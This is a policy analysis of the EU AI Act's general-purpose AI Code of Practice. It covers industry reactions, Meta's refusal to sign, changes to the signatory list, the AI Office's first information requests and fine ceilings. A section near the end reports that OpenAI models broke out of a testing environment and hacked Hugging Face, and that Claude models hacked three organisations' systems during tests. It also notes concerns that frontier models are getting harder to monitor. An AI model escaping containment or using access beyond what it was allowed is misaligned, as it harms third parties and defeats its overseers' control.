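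CCIA welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules as "the bare minimum" and criticised negotiators for keeping a duty to register certain systems that companies have assessed as not high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports BSA's view that the deal left substantial legal uncertainty. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), another industry association, had warned of this in February, urging lawmakers to pass the delay quickly and deal with the Act's structural problems separately so that they would not sacrifice reform in the rush.

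The European Parliament was similarly divided. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the liberal Renew group and several groups on the right thought the Omnibus did too little to simplify the Act, while the Greens and the Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening it.

Neither the April joint statement nor CCIA's response to the deal asked for a delay to the GPAI rules. CCIA had called for one before those rules applied, but three months before enforcement it asked the Commission for guidance and codes of practice "without any further delay".

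## Who signed, why Meta refused, and what followed

Most of the big American and European model developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, several while criticising it. Meta was the most prominent company to refuse. By May 2026, CCIA was no longer asking for a delay to the GPAI rules.

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that Meta would not sign it. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers", and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also sided with the chief executives who had asked for a pause, and predicted that the Code would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies that build on them.

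Kaplan did not name any measure, so readers cannot check his claim about scope against the text as they can CCIA's. If he meant external evaluations, his claim had some basis, though "far beyond" would still be an exaggeration. He had already called the Code's requirements unworkable in February 2025, when only two drafts existed.

The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to accept as a reason for refusing. Parts of the Code are vague, such as the promise to follow opt-out methods that the industry has yet to agree on, but a company that does not sign has to rely on "alternative adequate means", which the Act does not define. Meta also had no need to decide that week, because there was no deadline for signing. The Commission published its guidelines on the same day as Kaplan's statement and confirmed two weeks later that the Code was adequate.

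The Commission answered that Meta would still have to comply with the Act and show that it complied by other means, and that it might face more scrutiny from the AI Office. Kaplan did not explain in his statement what those other means would be.

### The companies that signed

Some signatories had complaints much like Meta's. Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. He was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Google, Amazon and Meta all belong to the trade group CCIA, so its members disagreed about whether its objections were a reason not to sign.

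Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code harmed innovation and the copyright provisions were overreach. xAI evidently found the safety chapter tolerable, unlike CCIA.

Mistral's chief executive signed the letter asking for a two-year pause, and the company signed the Code later the same month. A company can want more time and still decide, once the Commission has refused a delay, that the Code is the easiest way to comply.

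On 11 July, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign, but argued in the same announcement that Europe had concentrated too much on regulation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was cautious at first, saying on the day Meta refused that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. Anthropic was the most favourable of the large developers. It said that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and pointed out that the required safety frameworks resembled its own policy for managing model risks. Signing therefore probably changed less for Anthropic than it would have for Meta.

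The US government opposed the Code as well, and its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission against the draft in April 2025.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gives the number of first signatories on 1 August. The number on the European Commission's website later rose and then fell. One version of the page lists 28 companies plus xAI, while the latest, from September 2026, lists 21 plus xAI. Eight names have gone:

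- Accexible
- AI Alignment Solutions
- Cyber Institute
- Euc Inovação Portugal
- Humane Technology
- Lawise
- re-inventa
- Virtuo Turing

One company, AI Studio Delta, has joined.

The Commission gives no reason for the changes. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed organisations that do not provide general-purpose models. The second explanation seems likelier for at least some of them, since none is a well-known model developer, but this is a guess. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on both versions, so the shorter list does not show a retreat by the industry.

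Meta is on neither. Nor are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers.

### Meta and the labelling code

In July 2026 Meta signed a different EU code of practice on AI, the labelling code, which helps companies comply with Article 50 of the AI Act. That code does not cover documenting a model, respecting copyright in training or managing systemic risk, so signing it does not help Meta prove compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

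The labelling code also covered work that Meta was already doing. Markus Reinisch, the company's head of public policy for Europe, wrote in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta had been working on labelling since February 2024 and belonged to industry groups developing common methods, including the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. But he warned that a growing number of labels would overwhelm people and add regulatory complexity. His post does not mention the GPAI Code.

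Meta evidently does not object in principle to signing a voluntary code under the AI Act, so its objection to the GPAI Code must be to something in the content. That makes it more frustrating that Meta has not said which measures it rejects.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office's powers over GPAI models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office had said it preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss open questions with a provider, and planned to continue them alongside its new powers.

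The AI Office first used those powers three weeks later. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent providers a letter headed "Simple request for information" on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

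Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. The two versions of the signatory list combined name fewer companies than that, so at least a few recipients had not signed.

Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On safety, the Commission asked how developers protected their models from theft by people or by an AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. The question about outside evaluators concerns the measure that CCIA had singled out as too prescriptive.

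On copyright, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many companies' summaries were cursory or missing. Every provider must publish this summary whether or not it signs the Code, so it is hard to blame the Code for a missing one.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls a request for information a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

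### Where this leaves Meta

It is not publicly known whether Meta received a request. The Commission did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked. Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models, but had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months.

Meta's duties also depend on how it releases its models. Models whose weights anyone can download can qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. Meta built much of its reputation in AI on such models, but it has since become more selective about releasing weights. Its first Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was closed, and *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder, its new flagship,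 in October.

Constantin writes that this choice "decides what it owes" under the Act. That is probably too strong, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, it very likely counts as such a model, and Meta would have the full set of duties with or without open weights.

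The maximum fine for a breach of the Act is 3% of a company's turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, and 3% of that is about $6 billion. A fine in 2027 would depend on Meta's revenue for 2026.

This is a ceiling, and actual fines could be far lower. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was, how long it lasted, and whether a fine is proportionate. The ceiling would be the same if Meta had signed, but by refusing, Meta gave up the chance to cite its commitments under the Code as a reason for a smaller fine.

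### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies under the most visible pressure so far both signed the code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public (Foo, 2026).

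The Commission's tone hardened in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

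In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of Euronews reporting, says the Office had found that the documents the companies had voluntarily provided were insufficient.

By November, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

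Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not apply to either incident because both happened during testing, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

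The law gives some support for that, since Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code's safety chapter is more explicit, with signatories recognising that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Commission cannot fine anyone for breaking the Code as such, but it can ask OpenAI and Anthropic why they did not do what they had agreed to do, which it could not ask Meta because Meta did not sign.

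### Are signatories at a disadvantage?

CCIA argued in a statement on 10 July 2025 that signatories would be worse off than non-signatories. The events of autumn 2026 seem at first to support this. Two signatories that told the Commission about their incidents early now face possible investigations. Borak also lists Meta's models among those involved in hacking incidents, but the reported follow-up questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

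But this is weak evidence that signing caused the trouble. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention worldwide, and the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so the Commission would have had reason to question both companies even if neither had signed. It may also have sent Meta questions that nobody has reported.

A better test is to compare what two companies must do before releasing similar flagship models when only one has signed the Code. Both have the same duties under the Act, so the non-signatory avoids only the Code's stricter requirements. It does not have to appoint outside evaluators if it can justify testing the model itself, it has no fixed number of days to report an incident, and it does not need a complaints procedure for rightsholders.

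In exchange, it must devise its own methods and persuade the AI Office that they satisfy the law. It also has no seat on the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the Code, as the European Commission explains.

Signing is probably the better choice for a small developer whose models carry no systemic risk, because it gets a ready-made documentation form and the safety chapter doesn't apply to it. A company as large as Meta can afford the lawyers to build an alternative, and by not signing it keeps the freedom to choose its own evaluations. CCIA's claim is most plausible for companies of that size, but even there it is weakened because the other large developers that signed are free to leave and none of the well-known ones has. This doesn't prove that they are content, since leaving would attract attention.

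Mätzler reads the AI Office's first requests, made in August, as showing that it expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is one lawyer's reading, and the Act requires non-signatories to comply with its articles, not the Code's chapters. If he is right, though, Meta will have avoided very little by refusing to sign.

The opposite risk is that officials fail to check what companies tell them. In a November open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. Without it, a company that signs and does the work could be worse off than one that merely asserts its own methods are adequate.
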